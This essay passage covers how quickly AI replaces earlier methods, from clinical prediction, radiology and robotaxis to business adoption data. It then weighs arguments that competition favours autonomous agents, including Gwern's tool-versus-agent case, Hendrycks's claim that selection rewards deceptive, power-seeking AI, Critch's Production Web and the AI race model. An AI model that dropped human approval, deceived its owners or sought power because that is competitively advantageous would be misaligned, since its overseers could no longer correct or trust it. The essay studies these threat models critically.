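In one experiment, participants and a statistical model each forecast how well business students had done, using the same information from the students' applications. Some participants were shown how the model's forecasts compared with the real results, some how their own compared, some both, and some neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model's results chose the model, compared with only about a quarter of those who had. Many of the people who rejected the model had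 just seen that its forecasts were more accurate than their own.

The same researchers found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts reduced the effect. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), participants chose between their own forecasts of students' test scores and those of an imperfect model. Fewer than half chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, but about seven in ten did when they could adjust each forecast by a few points. A limit of two percentile points worked about as well as a limit of ten. Participants who used the model with limited adjustments also made smaller errors than those who relied on themselves.

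The participants were mostly students and online workers playing for small sums, so doctors might not respond as well to two points of control. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is consistent with the two thirds who chose the model before seeing it err. Together, the experiments suggest that people resist a better system most when they see its individual mistakes. Google Translate's users also saw mistakes, but they had no older version to go back to.

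### Credit scoring and radiology

Lenders adopted the kind of formula that clinicians resisted. A traditional credit scorecard gives applicants points for facts such as payment history and existing debt, with weights estimated from data on past borrowers. By the 1990s, banks had replaced much of their loan officers' judgment with these scores. Bank managers could impose the change on their staff and count how many borrowers failed to repay.

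Lenders have had stronger reasons to hesitate over moving from scorecards to more complex learned models. In *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring*, Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues (2015) tested 41 methods on eight sets of loan data. Several newer methods predicted default better than logistic regression, the standard formula behind scorecards. For a lender with millions of customers, even a slightly better ranking of applicants could avoid many bad loans.

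But American law requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific reasons. With a scorecard, the lender can find them by checking where the applicant lost the most points. This doesn't work for a model made of hundreds of decision trees, because the effect of income may depend on age, debt and several other variables. The lender needs a second method to estimate which facts mattered most, and has to defend that estimate to a regulator. The law allows the stronger model but makes it harder to use.

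Learned systems have spread in radiology without displacing the radiologists they were expected to replace. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in diagnostic radiology, as Mousa (2025) reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. She attributes this partly to radiologists' other work, such as talking to patients and other doctors, and partly to rules and insurance policies that assume a doctor will sign off the result.

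The evidence that these systems can help is strong for breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly divided about 80,000 women into two groups. Two radiologists read every scan in the first group, the usual practice in Europe. In the second, software scored each scan for risk, two radiologists read the highest-risk scans, and one read the rest. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per thousand women in the second group and 5.1 in the first, and the second group required 44% fewer readings. Sweden's screening programmes could introduce the software without asking each patient's doctor, because one organisation invites the women, takes the scans and employs the readers.

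Giving software to individual radiologists is less reliable. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The system was more accurate than most of them, but their accuracy did not improve on average, because they gave its predictions too little weight. A hospital can therefore buy the more capable system and see no benefit until it changes which X-rays the AI reads and which the radiologists read.

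### Robotaxis

Waymo and Tesla disagree about how much engineers should build into a robotaxi. Waymo equips its cars with cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and gives them detailed maps made in advance. Tesla relies on cameras and a neural network that turns video directly into steering and braking. Both companies use learning heavily, but Tesla's design is closer to Sutton's advice because it leaves more for the network to learn.

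So far the more engineered design has led in deployment. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and was providing hundreds of thousands of paid rides a week in several cities by the end of 2025. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat monitoring the car. Tesla's cars are cheaper to equip and don't need a new map for every city, so a camera-only system could still spread faster and overtake Waymo's if it became safe enough.

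Waymo reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over 56.7 million miles in the same cities. A fair comparison with Tesla would need crash rates for both companies from similar roads with no supervisor in either car.

Road safety is also slow to measure. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet must drive to show that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If the fleet's true rate is *r* deaths per mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without a death is e^(−*rn*). A fleet with no deaths can rule out the human rate with 95% confidence once this chance, calculated at the human rate, falls to 5%, which happens when *rn* is about 3. Dividing 3 by the human rate gives about 275 million miles. A chess programmer can test a change over 60,000 games, but a robotaxi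 company needs years of driving and may have to start again after a major change to its software.

### Why invention, application and adoption run at different speeds

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor generalize observations like these in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they divide the process into stages. Invention produces new methods, and innovation turns those methods into products people can use. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give language models as an example of invention and an AI code editor as an example of innovation. Adoption is a person or company deciding to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of that use through society.

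Research, product development and adoption move at different speeds. A laboratory can improve a method in months by using more computation. Building a product takes longer, because developers need to learn how it fails in real use, and much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Adoption is then delayed until people change their habits and, sometimes, until whole organisations change how they work. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little at first. The gains came nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, after owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and trained workers differently.

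Narayanan and Kapoor think Sutton's lesson applies to methods, and they think people often misread it as a claim about products. For example, a social network's recommendation system runs on learned models, but its developers may still write around a million lines of ordinary code for everything else.

Safety requirements slow replacement further, since a developer can't let a system learn from serious mistakes. AlphaZero needed hours to improve by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have gone through a similar cycle of driving, collecting data and improving over more than two decades, because each expansion had to be safe enough before it could begin.

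Testing can also miss serious faults. Epic, a company that makes hospital software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. In the old records, this made the tool look good at predicting sepsis that a doctor had already noticed. A hospital that has been through this has good reason to distrust the next impressive test results.

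Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 applications of machine learning to decisions about individuals, such as those based on predictions of criminal or insurance risk. Most used simple regression with a few hand-chosen variables, and none used modern methods such as the transformer, the type of network behind language models. This fits their account, but simple methods may also remain in use because they are nearly as good for these tasks, as they often are on tables of data.

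Critics dispute the essay's conclusions more than its account of slow adoption. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply, accepts that AI spreads slowly in safety-critical fields and that benchmarks can miss real-world usefulness, but argues that the essay uses these points to play down AI's likely impact.

### The spread of chatbots and the Census figures

The rapid spread of chatbots is the obvious challenge to an account of slow adoption. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that 45% of American adults aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared, and that the share kept rising through May 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing an earlier estimate of 40% for the same month, respond that most people used the tools so rarely that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They add that counting users overstates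 AI's adoption relative to that of personal computers, because computers were expensive and a chatbot may be free. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* puts the pace of adoption at about that of personal computers in the 1980s.

Companies have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. The best record is a US Census Bureau survey that goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, traces the share using AI from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. During that period the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, and the measured share jumped to about 18%. Willison (2026) notes in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that answers to the two questions are not comparable, so the jump is not evidence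 that adoption rose.

On the new question, the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Tran (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, gives the July figure as 22%. The share therefore grew by about seven percentage points in under eleven months, while the best models improved greatly. The Bureau then replaced "AI" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reported that the share answering yes then slipped to 24.2%, while "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. The figures from the reworded question also need to be treated separately from the earlier ones.

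The share of firms using AI counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year employed 32% of workers. Adoption also varies by sector. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) reports that 39.7% of firms in the information sector and about 14% in retail used AI by early May 2026. Surveys of individuals can give higher rates than surveys of firms. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the 41% of individuals who said they used generative AI for work. Some employees presumably use chatbots that the person answering the survey for their company doesn't know about.

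Firms that adopt AI often make limited use of it. In the Census data, 57% of adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

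Cost does not seem to be holding the other firms back. In August 2026 the New York Fed asked businesses in its region why they had not adopted AI. More than a third cited privacy or security, a similar share cited accuracy, and about a third said they lacked staff with the right skills. Cost was the least common reason. *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (Garcia Luna, 2026) reports that most non-adopters say AI doesn't apply to what they do. Some of them are probably wrong, but a more capable model will not change their minds unless someone shows them a use for it.

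### Conditions for quick replacement

Four conditions would probably speed up replacement. The first is that one operator controls the decision, so nobody has to persuade thousands of professionals. The second is that the output is easy to check, which shortens the argument about whether the new system is better. The third is low liability, and the fourth is that the new system requires no new laws, buildings, data or working habits.

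Liability can outweigh a lead in capability. Suppose a radiologist misses 40 tumours in a large batch of scans and a program misses 20, but courts and insurers make each of the program's misses three times as expensive for the hospital. The radiologist's misses would then cost the hospital 40 units and the program's 60, so a hospital counting only its own costs would keep the radiologist, even though the program would be twice as good for patients. The program would have to miss fewer than 14 tumours to be worth adopting, unless it also saved enough on salaries.

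| Case | One operator | Easy to check | Low liability | Same surroundings | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Network added in 2020, old formula gone in 2023 |
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Immediate replacement for Chinese to English |
| Weather | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Learned and physics models side by side |
| Clinical prediction | No | Slowly | No | No | Minority use after half a century |
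| Complex credit models | Yes | Slowly | No | No | Scorecards still attractive |
| Radiology | Rarely | Partly | No | No | Software assists, radiologists remain |
| Robotaxis | Within a fleet | No | No | No | Expansion city by city |
| Chatbots, personal use | Yes, each user | Often | Mostly | Yes | 45% of US adults in under two years |
| AI in firms | Partly | Varies | Varies | Rarely | 17.3% to 24.6% in under eleven months |

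The conditions fit these cases well, but they came in part from the cases themselves, and a rating such as "partly" is loose enough to be adjusted until the table fits. Two comparisons are more convincing because they hold the technology roughly constant. Lenders and clinicians had access to the same kind of statistical formula, but lenders, who could require its use and measure the results, adopted it much sooner. Individuals and companies had access to the same chatbots, but individuals, who could try one without a legal review or a new workflow, adopted them faster.

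The credit and robotaxi cases show that having a single operator is not enough for fast replacement. Weather forecasting also shows that the conditions for adopting a new system differ from those for retiring the old one. ECMWF could add AIFS quickly because doing so disrupted nothing, but it can't easily remove the physics model because AIFS depends on it.

A new company can also avoid some of these obstacles by competing with the incumbents instead of persuading them. Meehl's formula spread slowly because the people it would replace had to agree to use it. Waymo bought its own cars and competed with taxis for passengers, so it didn't have to convince taxi drivers to install its software.

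## The argument that competition selects the most capable and autonomous AI

Waymo got past the taxi industry by competing with it. Several writers on AI safety expect similar competition to spread AI through the whole economy and to reward systems that act on their own. If a company that lets software make decisions outperforms one that keeps people in charge, the cautious company must copy its rival or lose its customers, even if its managers have good reasons for caution. On this view, medicine and other professions that are slow to adopt AI will eventually do so too.

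### Tools and agents

The argument grew out of a proposal for making advanced AI safe. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished *tool AI* from *agent AI*. A tool AI calculates which action would best achieve a goal and shows the result to a person, while an agent AI does the same calculation and takes the action itself. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He thought very advanced AI could work this way too, and that it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

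*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by an independent researcher who publishes as Gwern, argues that users will keep turning tool AIs into agents because agents are worth more to them.

Part of the argument is that human approval limits how fast a system can run. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the most a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person's approval takes up a fraction *h* of the time and software does the rest *k* times faster than before, the whole process runs 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*) times as fast. Gwern gives the example of a trading algorithm whose human overseer accounts for half the delay, so the algorithm can never run more than twice as fast, however good the software becomes.

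The formula also implies that the pressure to remove people grows as AI improves. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes, 54 for the software and 6 for a person to approve the result. Dropping the approval saves only a tenth of the time. If the software becomes 100 times faster, its part takes about half a minute and the approval still takes six, so dropping the approval makes the job about twelve times faster. A company that readily accepted the delay of a human check with the old software might be unwilling to accept it with the new.

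Human involvement can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where players consult engines during the game, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the engine's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square. The radiologists who gave an AI system's predictions too little weight are a medical example.

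Developers have commercial reasons to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives customer demand as one of them. YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a viewer would watch next with one that accounted for how each recommendation would affect later viewing. According to a researcher on the project, the change improved YouTube more than any other launch had in two years.

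Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thinks the pressure to adopt them will persist and that users will prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. The fear of rare disasters can limit autonomy in trading, for example. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour when faulty software sent out a flood of unintended orders. Firms still let algorithms trade without human approval, but they can cap the size of the orders, so the pressure to remove one human check need not remove the others.

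People have used spreadsheets for more than forty years, and no agent has displaced them. Someone who wants to see how a rent increase would affect next year's budget needs a calculation, not software that renegotiates the lease. But this history is limited evidence that tools can compete with agents, because for most of that time nobody could have built an agent able to do an accountant's job. Such an agent might also use a spreadsheet, in which case the tool would survive and the agent would replace the person who used it.

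### Choosing computation, data and experiments

Gwern's more distinctive argument is that agents will also be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose among actions can use those choices to improve its own thinking and learning. A tool would therefore lose to an agent even at answering questions.

Some of the choices concern computation, such as using more steps on the hard parts of a problem and fewer on the easy parts. Others concern training data. A system that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns almost nothing from another dog photo, so it does better if it can request more cat photos. In the simplest mathematical case, a learner has to find the point on a line where the right answer changes from "no" to "yes". With randomly chosen examples, it needs roughly 1,000 labels to locate the point to within a thousandth of the line's length. If it can choose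 each example, it needs about ten, because each label can halve the remaining interval.

A learning system can also choose its own settings, such as the number of layers in a network, which researchers otherwise pick by trial and error. Finally, it can run experiments, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, and it became superhuman only after self-play took it into positions that no human game had contained.

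Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always report its answer without acting, so it can do whatever the tool does, and it does better wherever acting helps. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also covers only performance. It leaves out the buyer's risk that the agent will act when it should not, which the tool would not create.

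Most of these examples also involve a very limited kind of action. A program that selects its own training photos is an agent in Gwern's sense, but it does not handle money or send emails, and AlphaGo's experiments all took place on a simulated board. The examples are good evidence that choosing improves learning, but not that a system has to act in the outside world without approval to be intelligent.

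The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, but he expects specialisation. He thinks the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence is to train a very large model to predict a fixed body of data. Agents would be a layer on top of that model, which would do most of the intellectual work without being an agent itself. Barak had models of the GPT-3.5 generation in mind. Developers have since made much more use of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the results, so predicting fixed data probably contributes less to models' abilities than it did.

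Even on Barak's account, the step from tool to agent may be small. Gwern notes that GPT-3 could imitate agents convincingly after training only to predict text, presumably because people who were pursuing goals wrote much of that text. A single trained model can answer questions in a chat window or, with different software around it, run commands on a computer, so a company that has bought the model as a tool already has most of what it needs to use it as an agent.

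A tool AI's own advice could encourage people to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. The AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be one that the AI carries out itself.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, made the main case for a different outcome in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects many narrow services, each good at a bounded task such as translating, designing a part or testing code. According to Gwern's summary, Drexler grants the benefits of agency but thinks narrow tools will win economically anyway. A buyer of a translation service has no reason to pay for a system that could also run the company. Drexler still takes dangerous agents seriously, and in a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool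 AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated". His argument is about what most customers will buy, so a world of narrow services could still contain a few dangerous agents.

### Natural selection among AI systems

Gwern asks which systems users will choose, while Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety asks which traits will become common after many rounds of such choices. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ (variation), later ones must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some kinds must spread faster than others (differential fitness). The conditions don't require genes, so they can apply to ideas, products or software.

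AI systems probably meet all three conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks expects variation because armies, companies and individuals want different things from AI. There may be less variation than the number of AI agents suggests, though, because a few developers supply the models that most agents use. Retention is easy to satisfy because developers reuse code, data and training methods even when they train a model from scratch. Differential fitness holds for almost any product, since some sell better than others.

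His example of selection outside biology is the web browser. Internet Explorer was slow and insecure, and users gradually left it for Google's Chrome. Microsoft eventually built its next browser on the same underlying technology as Chrome. The example supports his claim about the direction of change, but it also suggests that selection can be slow. Chrome appeared in 2008 and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022, although users only had to download another browser to switch.

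The conditions establish that selection will happen without establishing which traits it will spread. Hendrycks justifies the conditions with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. With *z* for the trait, *w* for the number of copies each individual leaves, and a bar for an average, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*w*Δ*z*)/w̄

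The first term is selection, which raises the average of a trait if individuals with more of it leave more copies. The second term covers how the trait changes between a parent and its copies. Suppose half of all deployed agents act without approval, and each of them leads to 1.2 copies in the next generation, compared with 1 for each agent that asks first. Selection alone would raise the share that act without approval from 50% to 54.5%. But if developers add an approval step to a tenth of the new copies that would otherwise act without approval, the share falls to 49.1%. AI developers make changes of this kind with every release, which bacteria can't do with their offspring.

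Hendrycks would answer that competition also affects the developers. If some build careful agents, others will build less careful ones and take the careful developers' customers. He adds that coordination across the world's economies could prevent this, but it would have to be unprecedented.

He concludes that the most successful agents will be *selfish*, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. This definition often includes an AI that takes over someone's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also includes an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems. Because the definition is so broad, much of the conclusion follows from the fact that companies automate work. The alarming part is the further claim that deception and the pursuit of power help a system spread.

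Hendrycks supports this claim by comparing an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. This is the same reasoning as Gwern's proof, and it also leaves out what the extra options can cost the owner. A company whose agent commits fraud may be fined and may lose customers. Hendrycks is right that the second agent earns more if detection is unlikely or the fine is small.

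His historical evidence is that AI has become harder to understand as it has improved, from Deep Blue's readable rules to networks that learn features nobody designed. Stockfish's move from a handwritten formula to a network fits this pattern well. But chess players gave up only the ability to read the formula, and it is harder to see why customers would accept an AI that ignored their instructions.

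### The selection equation

A simple model shows how quickly selection would work and what determines its direction. Suppose the amount of work done by system A grows at a rate *a* per month and the amount done by system B at a rate *b*. If *x* is A's share of all the work, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)*s*, where *s* = *a* − *b*.

The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is small when hardly anyone uses A and when nearly everyone does, so A's share follows an S-shaped curve. The odds of A against B, *x*/(1 − *x*), grow by a factor of e^*s* each month. If A starts with a 1% share, the odds are 1 to 99, and A reaches half the market after ln(99)/*s* months. If *s* is 0.1, that takes 46 months, and getting from half to 99% takes another 46.

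The quantity *s* is A's net advantage to the people who decide whether to use it. It can be written as the extra benefit A provides, minus its extra price and risk and the extra supervision it needs, each converted into its effect on monthly growth. Capability affects *s* mainly through the benefit. The invented agents in the table all have the same capability lead over the tool they compete with.

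| Use | Benefit | Price | Risk | Supervision | *s* | From a 1% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting routine code | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.10 | Half after 46 months |
| Answering customers | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 | Half after 19 years |
| Approving loans | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 | Stays at 1% |
| Prescribing drugs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.05 | Halves about every 14 months |

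A system with the same lead in capability therefore takes over in one use and disappears in another. A safeguard that lowers performance, the alignment tax described earlier, reduces the benefit but may also reduce the risk, so it could increase or decrease adoption.

Gwern could reply that the costs in the other columns will fall. A more reliable agent makes fewer expensive mistakes and needs less checking, so a better model would move loan approval toward the first row even if its price stayed the same. This is a reasonable expectation for supervision meant to catch the system's errors, but less so for supervision that the law requires whatever the error rate, such as the doctor's signature in radiology.

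The equation also assumes that *s* is the same for every user. If an agent's advantage is 0.1 for 30% of the work and −0.1 for the rest, its share levels off at 30%, and the tool keeps the other 70% indefinitely. Barak's specialisation and Drexler's services would produce this outcome. For agents to take over the whole market, *s* has to be positive for nearly all of the work.

### Competing automated firms

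Selection can also work on the companies that use AI. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story he calls the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Developers create software that can manage a company, and it spreads because firms that don't automate their decisions fall behind. The most automated firms deal faster with one another than with anyone else, and after a few years they can supply all their own needs. They make goods so cheaply that they don't violate antitrust law, which is based on harm to consumers. Eventually they use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

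In one version of Critch's scenario, managers are the first to lose their jobs to software, and in another, engineers are. In a third, the banks automate too, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms and grow faster until the stricter countries give way. Critch varies the details to show that the outcome hardly changes. He compares the process to a group walking to a restaurant, who get there even if different people take the lead along the way. If so, making any one company or AI system safe would not be enough, and he recommends also reducing the competitive pressure.

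The premise that automated firms outcompete others is the selection equation applied to companies, and it holds where automating decisions gives a net advantage. The way countries compete for investment lends some support to the premise about regulation, though Critch himself cites work showing that safety standards in some industries have risen under competition.

The premise about goals is the weakest. In the story, each firm's software pursues something like maximum production because its training rewarded productive business practices. But a firm whose software faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully and trade just as fast, and its shareholders would not want it to use up their drinking water. Competition favors the unfaithful firm only if making software faithful costs money or reduces performance, so the story depends on the size of this penalty, called the alignment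 tax.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *q* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The model assumes that precautions lower a team's score, which is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*.

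A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *q* by a small amount *d* raises its chance of winning by *d*/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *eq*, so the expected gain from the cut is *eqd*/μ. But the team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those the cut adds *d* to the chance of disaster, for an expected loss of *d*/*n*. The gain and loss balance when *q* = μ/(*en*), and if this exceeds 1, the teams take full precautions. More teams and more enmity both lower safety, while a larger μ raises it,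 because cutting safety helps a team less when skill matters more.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap between the two leading teams matters. The second team can overtake the leader by cutting its safety far enough, but it won't do so once the leader's safety level has fallen to the gap divided by *e*, the enmity between teams. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a gap of 0.3, the leader therefore chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. A leader whose gap is 1 or more can take full precautions.

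The table gives the formulas' results for a race in which μ is 2, meaning skill can matter up to twice as much as precautions.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Information about capabilities usually makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak takes safety risks to make up the difference, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes them to stay ahead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take safety risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely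 to be weak than the best of two.

The most capable team wins in all three cases. Cutting safety doesn't change any team's place in the race, because the others cut theirs too, and the only lasting effect is a higher chance of disaster. The model therefore supports the belief that the most capable system wins, but also gives reason not to be reassured by it.

Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to their model's no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Public benchmarks have moved the field toward the public-information case, which makes the model's results more worrying. Some laboratories have since weakened their pledges to pause development, as the model would predict, though policy changes can have many causes.

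The model is much less informative about ordinary sales of AI. In it, one team wins a single prize, whereas in 2026 several developers sell competing systems, and one that falls behind can catch up within months. The model also leaves out customers, courts and insurers, who could make unsafe products expensive before any disaster. It fits best if the first developer to reach some level of capability would gain a permanent lead.

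### A tool economy and an agent economy

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much an economy would give up by restricting itself to AI tools. It compares two extreme scenarios from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but can't replace them. In Agent World, AI systems can do the work of people, including research, and companies can create more of them by buying more computing power.

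Both worlds use the same growth model, in which output depends on equipment, labour and a stock of ideas that researchers add to. New ideas become harder to find as the stock grows, so growth slows in a world with only human researchers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, varying assumptions such as how many agents a unit of computing power can support.

Average growth was 2.0% a year in Tool World and 5.8% in Agent World, compared with 1.8% without further AI. By 2045 the agent economy was on average about 3.6 times the size of the tool economy, though a few runs with explosive growth raise that average. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%, which over twenty years would make the agent economy only about 1.7 times as large as the tool economy. In about 2% of runs, Tool World came out slightly ahead because agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce.

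These results depend heavily on how the worlds are defined. Sytsma assumes that human population limits growth in Tool World and that an agent in Agent World is always at least as productive as an average worker. He also assumes that developers have solved the problem of making agents safe and that the transition costs nothing. This sets the risk and supervision terms in the selection equation to zero, so the study gives an upper limit on the advantage of agents. Sytsma estimates that safety or other benefits would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP to justify staying with tools until 2045.

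The study also measures the incentive for a whole economy, which can differ from a company's. In the model, new ideas raise productivity everywhere, so a firm that used tools instead of agents would still benefit from discoveries made by other firms' agents. Countries face a similar choice, although a government worried about its military position might care more about its economy's relative size than its growth. Sytsma also found large gains only when agents made up more than 90% of researchers, while shares between 10% and 50% brought small improvements. If that is right, the benefit of adopting agents would be smallest early on, when most organisations are still deciding.

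### Evidence on the use of agents

If competition pushes companies toward autonomous systems, agents should be spreading, and the firms that use them should be pulling ahead of their competitors. The consulting firm McKinsey asks about both in its annual survey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken et al., 2026) reports answers that 1,719 people gave in May and June 2026. The survey defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own.

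Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure was almost unchanged at 22%. In the selection equation, the rise at large organisations corresponds roughly to an *s* of 0.05 a month, and at that rate they would reach 90% in a little over four years. For smaller organisations, *s* was close to zero. These are shares of respondents, not of firms or of work, so a company counts as scaling agents even if they handle a tiny part of its work.

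No business function had more than about 12% of respondents scaling agents. They were most common in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, where staff can often test the output and undo mistakes, which makes agents less risky and easier to supervise. About 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling simple chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about 20% for agents. This shows that a less autonomous product can keep a large lead for years after agents become available, but not that companies prefer chatbots, which had a head start.

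There are signs of the pressure Gwern describes. Nearly a third of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build the function itself with coding agents. Software companies that lose sales this way have a reason to use agents themselves. But operating costs, including the price of tokens, work against this pressure, and about a fifth of respondents said these costs had limited their use of AI.

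The evidence that adopters are pulling ahead is much weaker. In 2026, 37% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, which McKinsey regards as essentially unchanged from the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported the year before. About 6% said AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and described its impact as significant, the same share as a year earlier. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive.

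The survey question covers all AI, and respondents are estimating an effect that few companies measure. Profits may also follow with a delay, as they did for factories that installed electric motors. Even if the figures are accurate, flat profits are consistent with the competitive argument. When every firm in an industry adopts the same technology, competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, so each firm has to adopt it just to keep the profit it had. Another possible explanation is that most agents don't yet save enough to matter. To tell which is true, researchers would need to know whether firms that held back from agents lost customers to firms that used them, which a survey of employees' impressions can't show.

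## How buyers trade quality against price

When operating costs limit how much AI a company can use, it has to decide how much extra capability is worth. Economists commonly model such decisions in two ways. In the logit model, buyers value any increase in quality and weigh it against price. In the threshold model, each task needs a certain level of quality, and any quality beyond that has no value.

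### The logit model

The logit model gives each product a value,

*v* = *a* × quality − *b* × price + everything else,

where *a* is how much buyers care about quality and *b* is how much they care about price. "Everything else" covers brand, speed, trust and habit. The share of purchases that goes to product *i* is then

share of *i* = exp(*v* of *i*) / sum of exp(*v*) over all products.

The formula assumes that individual tastes vary randomly around *v*, so a product with a lower value still suits some buyers best and keeps some of its sales.

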